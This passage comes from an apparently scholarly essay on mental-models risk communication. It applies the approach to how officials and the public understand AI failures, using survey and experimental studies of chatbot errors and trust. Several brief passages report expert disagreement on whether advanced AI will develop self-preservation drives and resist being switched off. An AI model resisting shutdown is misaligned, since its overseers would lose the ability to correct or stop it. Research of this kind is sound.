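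A simple model shows why the difference matters. If the same fraction of a substance leaves the air each day, the share left at time $t$ after emissions stop is

$$\text{share left} = e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the average time that the substance stays in the air. If soot stays for three days on average, only about 0.005% is left after a month. If carbon dioxide stayed for 200 years on average, 78% would be left after 50 years. Carbon dioxide doesn't really decline this neatly, because oceans and plants absorb some of it much sooner than the rest. Still, a government can clean up smog after it becomes intolerable, and it can't do the same with carbon dioxide. About a quarter of respondents thought that if climate change became serious, people would be able to stop it then.

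Experts can cause this kind of borrowing. Gibson and colleagues describe a geoscientist who explained underground carbon dioxide storage by talking about a "bubble" of gas. A listener came away thinking that a large bubble could burst at any moment, an idea that greatly distressed some participants.

### Beliefs too vague to act on

In 1992, the Pittsburgh respondents couldn't tell actions that would reduce global warming from actions that are good for the environment in general. The belief that "pollution" causes warming is roughly right, but it gives no reason to choose a coal tax over a ban on littering. That idea had become less common by 2008. Bostrom, Crosman and colleagues report in *Got gas?* that only 9% of respondents that year volunteered reducing pollution as a way for the United States to deal with climate change.

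How vague people's understanding is depends partly on how well they connect what they know. Doyle, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice*, asked 31 people in New Zealand where uncertainty in natural hazards science comes from. Eleven were scientists, ten were members of the public without advanced scientific training, and ten were professionals with some training, such as planners, policy analysts and emergency managers. Participants wrote their ideas on sticky notes, grouped the notes and drew links between the groups.

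People with more scientific training had more organised maps. The scientists wrote about formal models of risk and likelihood, while the public wrote more about control and safety. Of these groups, the professionals are most like overseers. A disorganised map can be free of errors, but its owner may find it harder to see which of her concerns a safeguard would address.

### Which mistakes lead to bad decisions

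Borrowed concepts are probably the most dangerous because people borrow the remedy too. People who think spray cans cause global warming tend to conclude that banning them would help, as many did in the 2010 survey. They also have little reason to ask for advice, since they believe they understand the problem. A missing concept is about as harmful if it concerns the remedy, as it did for radon. A false belief about a minor cause may do no harm. The villagers' belief in underground rivers matters if someone wants to drill a well, but otherwise hardly affects what they do.

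The evidence that such mistakes change decisions is weaker than these examples suggest. Dryden and colleagues tested whether people's answers about carbon dioxide predicted their agreement that the only way to avoid serious changes in the climate is to act now. After accounting for political party, they found that beliefs about how long the gas stays in the air did not significantly predict agreement.

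A set of answers that the researchers called "indiscriminate green beliefs" did predict support. These were blaming nuclear power or spray cans for climate change, or thinking that renewable energy could reliably supply the country's electricity. Among Republicans who gave at least one of these answers, the estimated probability of supporting action now was 98%, compared with 17% among those who gave none. Only 11 Republicans gave none, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, and the belief about renewable energy is not obviously a mistake. Even so, many people seem to have supported action for reasons that had little to do with how climate change works. Of those who correctly said that climate change is mainly human-made, 54% also blamed spray cans, compared with 22% of those who thought it was natural.

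One explanation is that these questions partly measure concern. Researchers at the Cultural Cognition Project point out that people who agree with true statements about climate change are also likely to agree with false ones, as long as the statements express worry about the environment. Someone scoring such a questionnaire could easily mistake a respondent's concern about climate change for their mental model of it.

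The question about acting now was also very broad. A person can support "action" without knowing how long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, but would have more trouble choosing between a small cut this year and a large one in 2050. The details of a mental model probably matter more when the decision is detailed, as it is for someone writing conditions into a contract, though Dryden and colleagues didn't test this.

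### Whether correcting a model works

The Carnegie Mellon team tested its own method in 1994, when Bostrom and colleagues compared three brochures about radon in homes. They wanted to see whether text written to fill gaps and correct mistakes in readers' knowledge worked better than an existing brochure. They randomly assigned readers to a brochure, then used think-aloud sessions, a true-false test and problems to find out what each group had understood.

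Boase and colleagues include the test in their review, *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*. They report that in every study with a comparison text, the text based on mental models did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. However, the radon readers were not drawn from the people who most needed the brochure, and the team that wrote the new text also wrote the questions about it.

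Boase and colleagues screened 2,504 references for their review. They found more than 100 papers that had used the mental models approach, but only 12 that had also designed and tested a communication. They state in the abstract that all 12 tested it against a control (a group that got some other text or none), but in their detailed count, only eight did. Five studies assigned people at random, and only four tested the communication on its intended audience.

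All 12 studies reported some benefit. Eleven measured knowledge, and most of those found a significant improvement over either what participants had known before or what a control group knew. These results are encouraging, but even a mediocre method could be expected to produce them. Researchers usually wrote the questions themselves, and readers do better on questions that their brochure happens to answer. Some control groups were also easy to outperform. One study of radiation from mobile phone masts gave its control group a text about a Swiss abbey. Studies that found no benefit may not have been published. Seven of the 12 studies had at least one of the approach's inventors as an author, though Boase and colleagues saw no sign that these had better results than the others.

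Only one of the 12 measured what people did afterward. Downs and her colleagues made an interactive video for young women about contraception and sexually transmitted diseases, and compared it with a book containing the same information and with a brochure. Six months later, women in the control groups were twice as likely as the video's viewers to have been diagnosed with such a disease. The viewers were also less likely to report having sex during the first three months, but not during the next three. Condom use didn't differ significantly between the groups.

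This is the best evidence that the approach can change behaviour, but it's odd evidence that it does so by correcting mental models, because the women who watched the video didn't know significantly more than the others. The book covered the same material, so the format could account for the difference in behaviour. Viewers chose the parts relevant to them and could watch again later.

People can also know a great deal about a hazard and do little about it. *Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* (1989) surveyed New Jersey residents whose home tests had found high radon levels. They were well informed, but their responses had little to do with how much radon was in their homes. More of them were too optimistic than too alarmed.

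Information sometimes changes people's minds. Ranney and Clark found that almost no Americans could explain how global warming works, and that explaining it to them made both liberals and conservatives more willing to accept that it is happening. A few well-chosen statistics also increased acceptance, while misleading ones reduced it. But people who accept that warming is real still have to decide what to do about it.

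The study in the review closest to oversight concerned chemical risks in small companies, where managers decide on precautions for their staff. The researchers struggled to recruit participants, and only 7% to 12% of the companies returned their postal survey. None of the 12 studies measured whether an official made a better decision on other people's behalf. A good briefing will therefore probably teach an overseer something, but it is much less certain that she will then ask for a different contract.

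A briefing can also do harm by correcting only part of a mental model. Bostrom warns that people who learn how serious a risk is but not how to control it may just become more anxious. A city manager who hears only that a chatbot invents rules might reject a useful product that she could have made safe enough with a few conditions.

### When the experts are wrong

All this assumes that the expert model is right. Johnson, who objected to treating expert knowledge as the baseline, cites the British sociologist Brian Wynne, including his *Sheepfarming After Chernobyl* (1989). In 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep and expected to lift the restrictions within three weeks, because its scientists, reasoning from how clay soils behave, thought the soil would soon lock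 the caesium away. The peaty soils of the hills held caesium much less tightly, so plants kept taking it up and sheep kept eating it. Some farms remained under restrictions for decades.

The farmers hadn't worked out how caesium behaves in peat, but they knew that conditions varied from one valley to the next, and they distrusted scientists who spoke as though every hillside were the same. An influence diagram drawn with the government's scientists that spring would have shown contamination falling within weeks, and a farmer who doubted this would have scored lower for accuracy.

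Experts make less dramatic mistakes too. Bostrom's examples include relying on limited data, leaving out human error and trusting their own analyses too much. Experts also disagree. In one study she cites, life scientists considered nuclear power riskier than other scientists did, and scientists at universities saw more risk in it than those who worked as business consultants. A researcher who consulted only one of these groups could end up with a noticeably different diagram from one who consulted another.

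Adding interviewees' concepts to the diagram can fill some of the gaps that experts leave. Gibson and colleagues put both groups' concepts into a single diagram, using ovals for those that only non-experts had raised, such as water and flooding. They also reproduce a diagram about falling down the stairs from the Carnegie Mellon book. An architect would think of the lighting and the height of the steps, but only the person who lives in the house would think of where the cat sleeps. Other researchers have gone further and involved non-scientists from the start. Boase and colleagues describe a flood-warning project in which a range of interested people helped build the expert model.

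Some of what interviewees mention is easy to add to an expert's diagram. No architect would deny, for example, that people trip over cats. Beliefs that contradict the experts are harder to handle. People sometimes say they can feel the electric and magnetic fields under a power line. A person can feel a very strong field but is extremely unlikely to encounter one in daily life, so Bostrom concludes that this belief is probably a misconception. She admits that it isn't always easy to tell a misconception from a disagreement.

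The interviews can't settle such cases because they record only what people believe. When someone with long experience of a place or a system contradicts the diagram, the researcher could mark the statement as disputed and look for a way to test it. In Cumbria, that would have meant sampling soil from the hills before promising the farmers that the ban would last three weeks.

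## What people say about how AI fails

Researchers have no account of AI failure as settled as the physics of radon, and they haven't agreed on how to ask people about it. Studies of people's mental models of AI have multiplied since 2018, but Sanchez and colleagues say the results are hard to compare because each technique is based on different assumptions about what a mental model is.

### Ways of asking

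Researchers often ask people directly, in an interview or in an open text box on a questionnaire. Interviews like the ones about radon capture whatever a person can put into words, even if she has never used the system, which makes them the obvious choice for studying overseers. They tend to miss habits and expectations that people have never had a reason to mention.

People reveal more of their beliefs about a system when they think aloud while using it, as Norman's calculator users did. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes a common method that combines thinking aloud with questioning, in which the researcher asks people what they are thinking while they carry out a task. In a related exercise, teach-back, participants explain the system as if teaching it to someone. But thinking aloud requires a working system, and an overseer may have to make decisions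 before one exists.

Drawings can reveal gaps in people's understanding that their spoken answers don't. Suppose a researcher asks the city manager with the benefits chatbot to draw what happens to a resident's question after the resident presses "send". If she draws only the resident and the chatbot, she has left out the vendor's computers and probably hasn't wondered who else can read the question.

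In a prediction task, the researcher shows people a series of cases and asks what the system will do with each one. This comes closest to the definition of a mental model, since people use mental models to predict. Counting correct predictions can mislead, though, when the system is usually right. Suppose the chatbot answers 90 out of 100 test questions correctly. Someone who knows nothing about it and always predicts success will be right 90% of the time. If the city manager predicts 20 failures and catches 8 of the 10 real ones, she will be right only 86% of the time, although she knows far more about where the chatbot goes wrong. A fairer score subtracts her false alarms from the failures she foresaw:

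$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{failures foreseen}}{\text{all failures}} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{all successes}}$$

The person who always predicts success now scores 0, while the manager scores $8/10 - 12/90$, or about 0.67.

Researchers can also infer beliefs from what people do. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues for using records of how people play games that involve AI, in addition to what the players consciously report. Overseers don't leave records like these, and the nearest equivalent may be the conditions an official has written into past contracts, which show what she was worried about when she had to act.

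*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) cites studies in which different techniques converged on the same mental model, a more optimistic view of comparing techniques than that of Sanchez and colleagues. The two views are compatible, because techniques that sometimes agree won't always do so. It is safest to use two. If the manager says in an interview that the chatbot will admit when it doesn't know, and then predicts that it will decline to answer an obscure question, the researcher can be fairly confident that she believes what she said.

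Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy reviewed 88 studies in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* and found that researchers rarely chose a technique on theoretical grounds. The choice depended more on the kind of system and the habits of each research community. Some studies evaluated how well people understood one particular system, while others looked for the theories people hold about a whole class of systems, such as chatbots. An overseer who approves a particular system without ever having seen it may have only a theory about its class to rely on.

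The same review found that the distinction between knowing what a system does and knowing how it works doesn't cover everything that researchers elicit. People also understand AI by analogy with other things, including human beings. A person who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine will expect out-of-date answers but may not expect invented ones. A person who thinks of it as a junior employee will expect it to admit when a task is beyond its ability and to learn from being corrected. The city manager mistakenly held both of these beliefs, which would have been reasonable about a junior employee. Like the people who thought that banning spray cans would stop global warming, she may have applied what she knew about something more familiar.

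### Explaining first, rating afterwards

Asking people how well they understand AI would be easier, but they would probably overrate their understanding. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this problem in 2002 with everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants first rated how well they understood each device. Then they wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and stayed low after a question that required real understanding, such as how to pick a lock.

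Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker when people rated their knowledge of facts (such as the capitals of countries), procedures (such as baking cookies) or the plots of films. One likely reason for the illusion is that people are rarely asked to explain how a lock works, so they seldom discover that they can't. They also confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it does it. When a device has visible parts, people mistake what they could work out by looking at it for what they already know.

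This last reason should matter less with AI, because nobody can see the parts of a neural network. Confusing the levels may matter more. "It predicts the next word" is true of many chatbots and sounds like an explanation, but you can't work out from it which questions a chatbot will get wrong. Rozenblit and Keil didn't study AI, so this is a guess about how their finding applies to it.

In practice, people should explain how an AI system fails before they rate their own knowledge of it. An official who has just tried to explain how a chatbot could give a resident the wrong rule can better judge how much she knows. She may improvise some of the explanation, as Doyle and Ford warn, but if her confidence drops when she hears herself give it, she has learned something that a knowledge rating would have hidden.

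### What 960 Americans expected to go wrong

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025 and asked them directly about failure modes (*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, 2026). The questions were about a chatbot called Waso, which the researchers had invented so that opinions about real products such as ChatGPT wouldn't affect the answers.

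Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios, many of which the researchers had adapted from incidents in public databases. In one, you are cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and ask a chatbot called Waso for nut-free recipes, and it suggests one that contains a cereal with nuts in it. In another, you are writing trivia questions and ask for all the African countries that begin with K, and Waso replies that there are none, even though Kenya does. Other scenarios concern how people use the chatbot. A lawyer pastes its output into court filings without checking it, and a newspaper writer uses it to make up a fatal train accident.

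The scenarios illustrated 12 failure modes from a list that members of the team had drawn up earlier by analysing reported incidents. Some arise in design, such as collecting people's data without their consent. Others arise in development and testing (hallucination, where the system presents false claims as facts), on release (not telling users how accurate the system is) or in use (malicious use, or using AI where the rules forbid it). The researchers left out two more, including the energy and labour needed to run the systems, which don't usually show up in a single conversation.

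Half of the participants read only the situation, then said what could go wrong, how likely that was and what might follow. The other half also read what Waso did wrong, and said how likely that was and what might follow. This design has an advantage over an interview that moves from open questions to specific ones, because the participants who saw the failures had not first been asked to think of their own.

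In the half that had to think of a failure, 26.7% of the answers mentioned hallucination and 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output. With about 480 people in that half, each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. Few people mentioned malicious use, improper collection and use of data, developers' failure to explain a system's limits, or the possibility that people might use a system in ways its developers hadn't anticipated.

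The researchers had already asked everyone to explain their opinion of what generative AI can do. Of those answers, 15.3% mentioned hallucination, 10.5% mentioned poor output, and 54.8% contained only praise. One person wrote, "I feel like AI is non biased and fact based."

The researchers created the category "poor or unsatisfactory output" while reading people's answers. It wasn't on the experts' list, and it covers complaints as different as gibberish, flattery and excessive length. Like the belief that "pollution" causes global warming, the belief that AI produces poor output is true but too vague to help an overseer much in writing a contract. A city can ask a vendor to measure how often a chatbot invents rules, but it would have trouble writing a clause against unsatisfactory output.

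Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to experience. Users see a chatbot's answers and can sometimes tell they are wrong, but they don't see how the developer collected the data. People who didn't use generative AI mentioned data collection more often, perhaps because it was one of their reasons for avoiding the technology. One said the technology "is built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism."

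This explanation implies that overseers who test a system themselves before approving it will probably get better at noticing bad answers, but a week of testing won't teach them anything about where the training data came from.

### Easy to believe, hard to think of

The half that read about specific failures found most of them likely. Every participant who read about students handing in essays written by Waso, against their teacher's instructions, rated this "very likely". Only one of those who read about Waso answering a request for a summary with gibberish did so. In general, people rated failures in how others use AI as more likely than failures of the technology itself, though failures of use were not the ones the first group had thought of most often.

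An earlier survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, found that people considered most chatbot risks unlikely. Li and colleagues suspect that stories led their own participants to give higher estimates, because a concrete situation is easier to relate to than an abstract risk. That seems right, but the higher estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, since a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. An official who hears about one chatbot disaster just before a meeting may overestimate the chance of a second.

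The harms that people described also depended heavily on the situation. The nut-free recipe and the missing country at trivia night both illustrate what the researchers call a failure of commonsense reasoning, but people predicted injury from the first and wasted time and the spread of false beliefs from the second. When Li and colleagues had asked about generative AI's impact in general, people most often mentioned lost jobs (12.8%), damage to the environment (11.6%) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). They described a much wider range of harms in response to the scenarios, including financial losses and trouble with the law.

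Li and colleagues conclude that people associate risks with the setting rather than the failure mode, and that participants tended to name the same harms whether or not they had read about the failure. Their detailed results support this for some scenarios but not others. The table gives the most common harm in five of the scenarios. About 20 people read each version.

| What you use Waso for | Harm named most often by people who saw no failure | Failure that the other group read about | Harm named most often by that group |
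|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a paper about a public figure | Trouble at school or college (12) | It gets facts about the person wrong | Trouble at school or college (16) |
| A question about property lines | Legal trouble (14) | It cites a law that doesn't exist | Legal trouble (17) |
| Finding fun places to visit nearby | Wasted time (8) | It gives out a real person's name and contact details | Disclosure of private information (10) |
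| Researching a current event | Trouble at school or college (11) | It copies long passages from a paywalled article | Financial loss (8) |
| Proofreading an article about a female chief executive | Trouble at work (7) | It changes "she" to "he" throughout | Stereotyping (6) |

In the first two rows, people foresaw the harm without help. Both failures are hallucinations, and anyone who expects a chatbot to make things up can work out what happens to a student or a homeowner who believes it. The other three failures come from the data that developers collected, and people named different harms after they read about the failure. For example, hardly anyone thinks of privacy when looking for something to do at the weekend, but half of the readers recognised the problem immediately when they were shown a stranger's phone number.

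The numbers are small, and coders had to sort free-text answers into categories, so no single row is strong evidence. Still, the last three rows come closest in this literature to showing a blind spot, because people understood the harm but had not imagined the system causing it. An overseer in this position already understands why privacy is important, but needs to be told that the system can give out phone numbers.

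### How much one answer can show

In the open question, Li and colleagues asked people for just one thing that could go wrong in the situation they had read about. A person who knows of ten failure modes can name only one, probably the first that comes to mind. So although 26.7% of answers named hallucination, some of the other 73.3% of people may have heard of it too.

The scenarios also limited the answers. Only two of the 24 illustrated malicious use, so if everyone who read those two had named it and nobody else had, it would have made up 8.3% of answers. A low figure for malicious use was therefore likely. Hallucination also had two scenarios, but it got more than three times as many answers as the readers of those two could have given, which suggests that it really is what people think of first.

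Li and colleagues point out that most scenarios also cast the reader as the person using Waso. If you are planning a dinner, you are unlikely to reply that you might use the chatbot to defraud somebody. An overseer such as a city manager is not the user, so she might find it easier to imagine residents misusing the chatbot or staff relying on it too much. This survey does not show whether she would.

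Other answers from the same participants show that people who didn't mention a problem weren't always unaware of it. Asked who should deal with the harms of generative AI, 48.9% named regulators or other government bodies and 46.7% named AI companies. Some of them volunteered what those bodies should address, including how developers collect and use data. They could see this as a political issue, though it had hardly come up when participants were thinking about a particular situation, such as planning a weekend. Few said auditors or oversight boards had a part to play.

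The participants were also unusually familiar with generative AI. Of them, 93% had used at least one generative AI tool and 85% had used ChatGPT, while a Pew survey from about the same time found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The invitation mentioned generative AI, which may have attracted enthusiasts. More than half of the users called themselves proficient, and the proficient users had the most favourable opinions. Such familiarity has become more common since, but many board members and legislators will have used AI less than these participants had. The non-users' answers suggest that these less experienced overseers would name different failures, but only 63 people in the survey used no generative AI, which is too few for firm conclusions.

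Despite these limits, the survey can be useful for studying overseers. It measures what comes to mind in about seven minutes, without an interviewer asking for more, and a busy official skimming a purchase request may not spend much longer on it.

### Experts and the public

*Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), by Brauner and colleagues, presented academic AI experts and members of the public with short statements about what AI might do in the future. According to the preprint, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), there were 71 statements, and participants rated each for likelihood, risk, benefit and how good or bad it was overall. The experts generally saw less risk and more benefit than the public did.

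For the NIST study *Reflection of Its Creators*, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 people who worked with AI. The two groups had broadly similar ideas about AI, though they expressed them somewhat differently, and both tended to describe it by comparing it with human beings.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Two people can agree that AI lacks judgement and still rate the risk of using it in medicine very differently, because one of them expects a doctor to check its work. That difference can come out in an interview but not in a rating. Neither project was designed to study failure modes, though. The closest question in the interviews by Jensen and colleagues was what AI does not do well, which invites answers about weak abilities ("it can't write jokes") more than answers about how a system in use could hurt somebody.

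The interviewers also asked everyone what they thought about data privacy in AI, so a researcher looking for blind spots would have to separate people who had already raised privacy from those who discussed it only when asked.

The public group was well educated, with 20 of the 25 holding at least a bachelor's degree. Surprisingly, only six of the 20 experts rated their knowledge of AI as "expert", while seven chose "high", five "moderate" and one "little". Some may have rated themselves lower out of modesty, or because better-informed people are more aware of how much there is to know. The ratings still raise the question of whose knowledge should be the standard when a researcher says that a non-expert has missed something.

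### Whose knowledge is the standard?

Li and colleagues took this question more seriously than most, and recruited eight experts to check that each scenario illustrated its assigned failure mode. Five were PhD students, two were master's students and one was an assistant professor. All were under 35. To qualify, they needed either a graduate course or a peer-reviewed publication in responsible AI. That standard is sensible for checking scenarios, but it would be a weak basis for telling a hospital board what it has overlooked, since it doesn't require having run an AI system in a hospital.

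Four of the experts judged each scenario. They first picked failure modes themselves, then read the researchers' explanation and said whether they agreed. A scenario passed if at least three agreed, and 21 of the 24 passed. The researchers moved two of the other three to a different failure mode and settled the third through discussion. In four of the 21 that passed, at least three experts had also picked some other failure mode, which leaves 17 scenarios with neither complication.

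The pass mark was fairly lenient, because the experts had read the researchers' reasoning before they agreed with it. If each expert goes along with a plausible explanation with probability $p$, regardless of its merits, a scenario passes with probability

$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4$$

When $p$ is 0.8, this comes to 82%, so about 20 of the 24 scenarios would pass even if the experts were only being agreeable. The experts may have been sincere, but 21 passes out of 24 is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, and their own first choices are better evidence.

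Some of the disagreement was about words. When Waso overlooks Kenya, the mistake could be called a hallucination or a failure of commonsense reasoning. The label doesn't matter to a person who only wants to know whether the answer can be trusted, but it would affect the score of an interviewee who said "hallucination" if the experts' diagram listed the mistake under "reasoning". One expert raised a deeper problem with the category of unanticipated use. Waso is a general-purpose chatbot, so it is hard to say which uses its developers failed to anticipate.

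Experts disagree about much larger questions than these, such as existential risk from AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and asked how well they knew several concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain sub-goals whatever their main goal is. The usual example is staying switched on, because a system that is off can't achieve much. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of the concept or had only heard of it, as had 70% of the academics.

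Not knowing a technical term does not necessarily mean that most AI experts have a blind spot. 43% were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory, but that doesn't suggest they can't train a model. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, and a researcher who counted only people who knew the technical term would have missed many of them.

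The disagreement about substance is harder to explain away. Field asked respondents to rate the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. For the claim that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, the averages were 1.57 and 3.27. These gaps are very large, although the averages are rough. The sample contained only about ten safety researchers, most from the fellowship programme where Field was working, and only about a tenth of the people he emailed replied.

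Field suggests that some scepticism about these risks comes from not knowing the research. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The reverse is just as plausible, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also had respondents read a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and their opinions hardly changed. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, we might expect a good introduction to the argument to change opinions more, though a single excerpt is a weak test.

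An expert diagram for an AI system that acts on its own therefore depends on which experts the researcher consults. Safety researchers will probably include the possibility that the system interferes with attempts to stop it, while a typical group of academics may not. An official who never mentions this possibility would appear to have a gap in their understanding when compared with a diagram that includes it, but not when compared with one that leaves it out.

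### Gaps without a settled standard

A further difficulty is that AI failures change over time, whereas radon has behaved the same way for all the decades people have been writing leaflets about it. Li and colleagues based the question about African countries on a real incident, but leading chatbots now answer questions like that without trouble. An official who didn't expect such a mistake would be right today, but might have scored badly against a list of failures from a few years ago. She could also make the opposite error and prepare for an old chatbot's mistakes when the vendor is offering a system that can send emails and change records.

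Some AI failure modes are well documented, so a "gap" in non-experts' understanding can mean more than their distance from whichever experts researchers happened to consult. Lawyers have put a chatbot's false citations into court filings, and chatbots have given out people's contact details. These cases are in public databases, so a list of failure modes built from them rests on events and not only on expert opinion. An official who buys a legal research tool without realising that it may invent a case has a gap in understanding, whatever safety researchers and academics think about self-preservation.

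Even a list based on incidents is biased, because people can only report failures they notice. Li and colleagues note that failures in how people use AI were the most common kind in their earlier analysis of public reports. A screening tool that misses more disease in one group of patients may never make the news, and the hospital may not find out for years. So although incident reports can establish that a failure mode is real, one that is missing from them may still be common.

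A researcher could deal with this by scoring documented and disputed failure modes separately. For a documented one, she can check whether the overseer mentions and understands it, as in the radon studies. She should also date the diagram and name the system and version it describes. For a disputed one, such as an AI system resisting shutdown, she has no agreed answer to score against, but she can still ask how sure overseers are and whether they know that specialists disagree.

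That last question can uncover a blind spot even where experts can't settle the underlying dispute. Suppose a board member says he is 100% sure the company can always switch the system off, so he has never asked the vendor to demonstrate it. He is wrong to be certain even if the safety researchers are wrong about the danger, and the vendor might need only an afternoon to demonstrate a shutdown.

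## How beliefs change after an AI system fails

An interview or survey records what an overseer believes at the time, but a later failure can change those beliefs. Suppose the city manager approves the benefits chatbot, then reads that a similar chatbot in another city gave a family the wrong income limit for food benefits. She has to decide what this means for her own chatbot, for the harder questions residents ask it, and for the translation tool she is about to buy.

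*Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) notes that research on people working with AI has typically treated decision-makers as static recipients of AI recommendations. The experiments that do follow changing beliefs mostly recruited members of the public, often online for a few dollars. Most overseers learn of failures by watching or reading about them, so the results are easier to apply to overseers when participants did only that than when they used a system repeatedly and lost something through its mistakes.

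### From one answer to other answers

People who have seen a chatbot answer one question form expectations about how it will answer others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) called this the "human generalization function" and measured it with an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tests in subjects such as law, mathematics and moral philosophy.

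When the researchers paired questions at random, people usually didn't change their estimate, so the team trained a small language model on the early responses to find pairs that would change people's minds. The model's predictions for 10,000 random pairs suggest that people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). This doesn't prove that people overreact to mistakes, because someone who expects a system to be right most of the time learns more from a wrong answer than from another right one.

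A more capable system can do worse in practice when users generalise badly from what they have seen it do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries both might give the first model only arithmetic and trust the second with all of mathematics. The second model would then make more mistakes, although it can answer everything the first one can.

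Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. For a user willing to rely on a model whenever it was more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. For a user who required 99% certainty, it matched them worst, though the gap between it and the best model was very small (0.379 against 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1). Those models are now several generations old, so the ranking is only of historical interest. How people generalise may have changed less, but the researchers expect that this could shift too as people get to know the technology.

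In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) think people misjudge AI systems by assuming that what is hard for humans is also hard for the system, which they call human projection. If an adult can't work out 7 times 8, you can reasonably conclude that he will struggle with algebra. In their view, people reason the same way about an AI system, even when different questions are hard for it.

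Some invented numbers show how it can mislead. Suppose the city manager thinks there is an 80% chance that her chatbot is a good one and a 20% chance that it is poor. She expects a good chatbot to get 98% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones right, and a poor chatbot to get 70% and 30% right. Before she has seen any answers, she should expect it to get 70% of hard questions right ($0.8 \times 80\% + 0.2 \times 30\%$). Then it gets an easy question wrong. On her assumptions good chatbots hardly ever do this, so the chance that hers is good falls to

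$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.30} \approx 0.21$$

and she now expects it to get only about 41% of hard questions right.

But suppose the questions people find easy are no easier for a chatbot, so that a good one gets 80% of all questions right and a poor one gets 30%. The mistake is then much weaker evidence that hers is poor, because even a good chatbot gets one easy question in five wrong. The chance that hers is good falls only to 0.53, and she should expect it to get 57% of hard questions right. Her arithmetic was correct, but her estimate was 16 points too low because she was wrong about which mistakes a good chatbot makes.

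Dreyfuss and Raux compared ChatGPT with people on 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, and the average person solved 67%. ChatGPT's success had no relation to how hard people found a problem, but participants still expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest.

In the next stage, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, learned whether it had solved another, and estimated again. Among the 425 who learned of a failure, estimates fell further when the failed problem was easy for people. The effect was much smaller than in the invented example. The researchers estimated that failing a typical easy problem lowered the chance participants gave ChatGPT by about five percentage points more than failing a typical hard one. For a human test-taker, the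 difference was about twice as large.

Projection can also make people too trusting. In another experiment, 117 participants each made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to ChatGPT or to a person, and found out each time whether their choice had solved it. The best policy was to give the easy problems to a person and the hard ones to ChatGPT, because people solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while ChatGPT solved 66% of each. When the software had a name and typed out its answers as if in conversation, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both sets, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box".

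Some people apparently kept mistaken beliefs about the AI even after sixty rounds of feedback. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. An official who hears that a model passed an MBA exam may therefore not think to ask whether it can copy a column of figures correctly.

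### Absurd mistakes

In Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment, parents learned about a chatbot's failures much as an overseer might learn about a failure from the news. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, had misunderstood the question. Other parents had rated all the answers as equally useless, but some were more absurd than others. In the researchers' example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice about where in the car to install one or, more absurdly, advice about baby food.

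The more absurd answers lowered participants' estimates of the chatbot Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the less absurd ones did, and their trust by 75% more. When offered a link to either Dewey or some parenting articles, 39% of those who saw the more absurd answers chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Later, 1.3% and 3.3% used it, but these are only about six and fifteen people. Dewey answered most questions well, so the absurdity of a mistake was a poor guide to how often it made mistakes.

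Overseers probably see a biased sample of AI mistakes. People are more likely to share a screenshot of a chatbot recommending baby food to somebody shopping for a car seat than one of a chatbot giving last year's income limit for food benefits, though the second mistake could do far more harm.

A newer experiment casts some doubt on the importance of mistakes on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 US adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for each diagram it got right.

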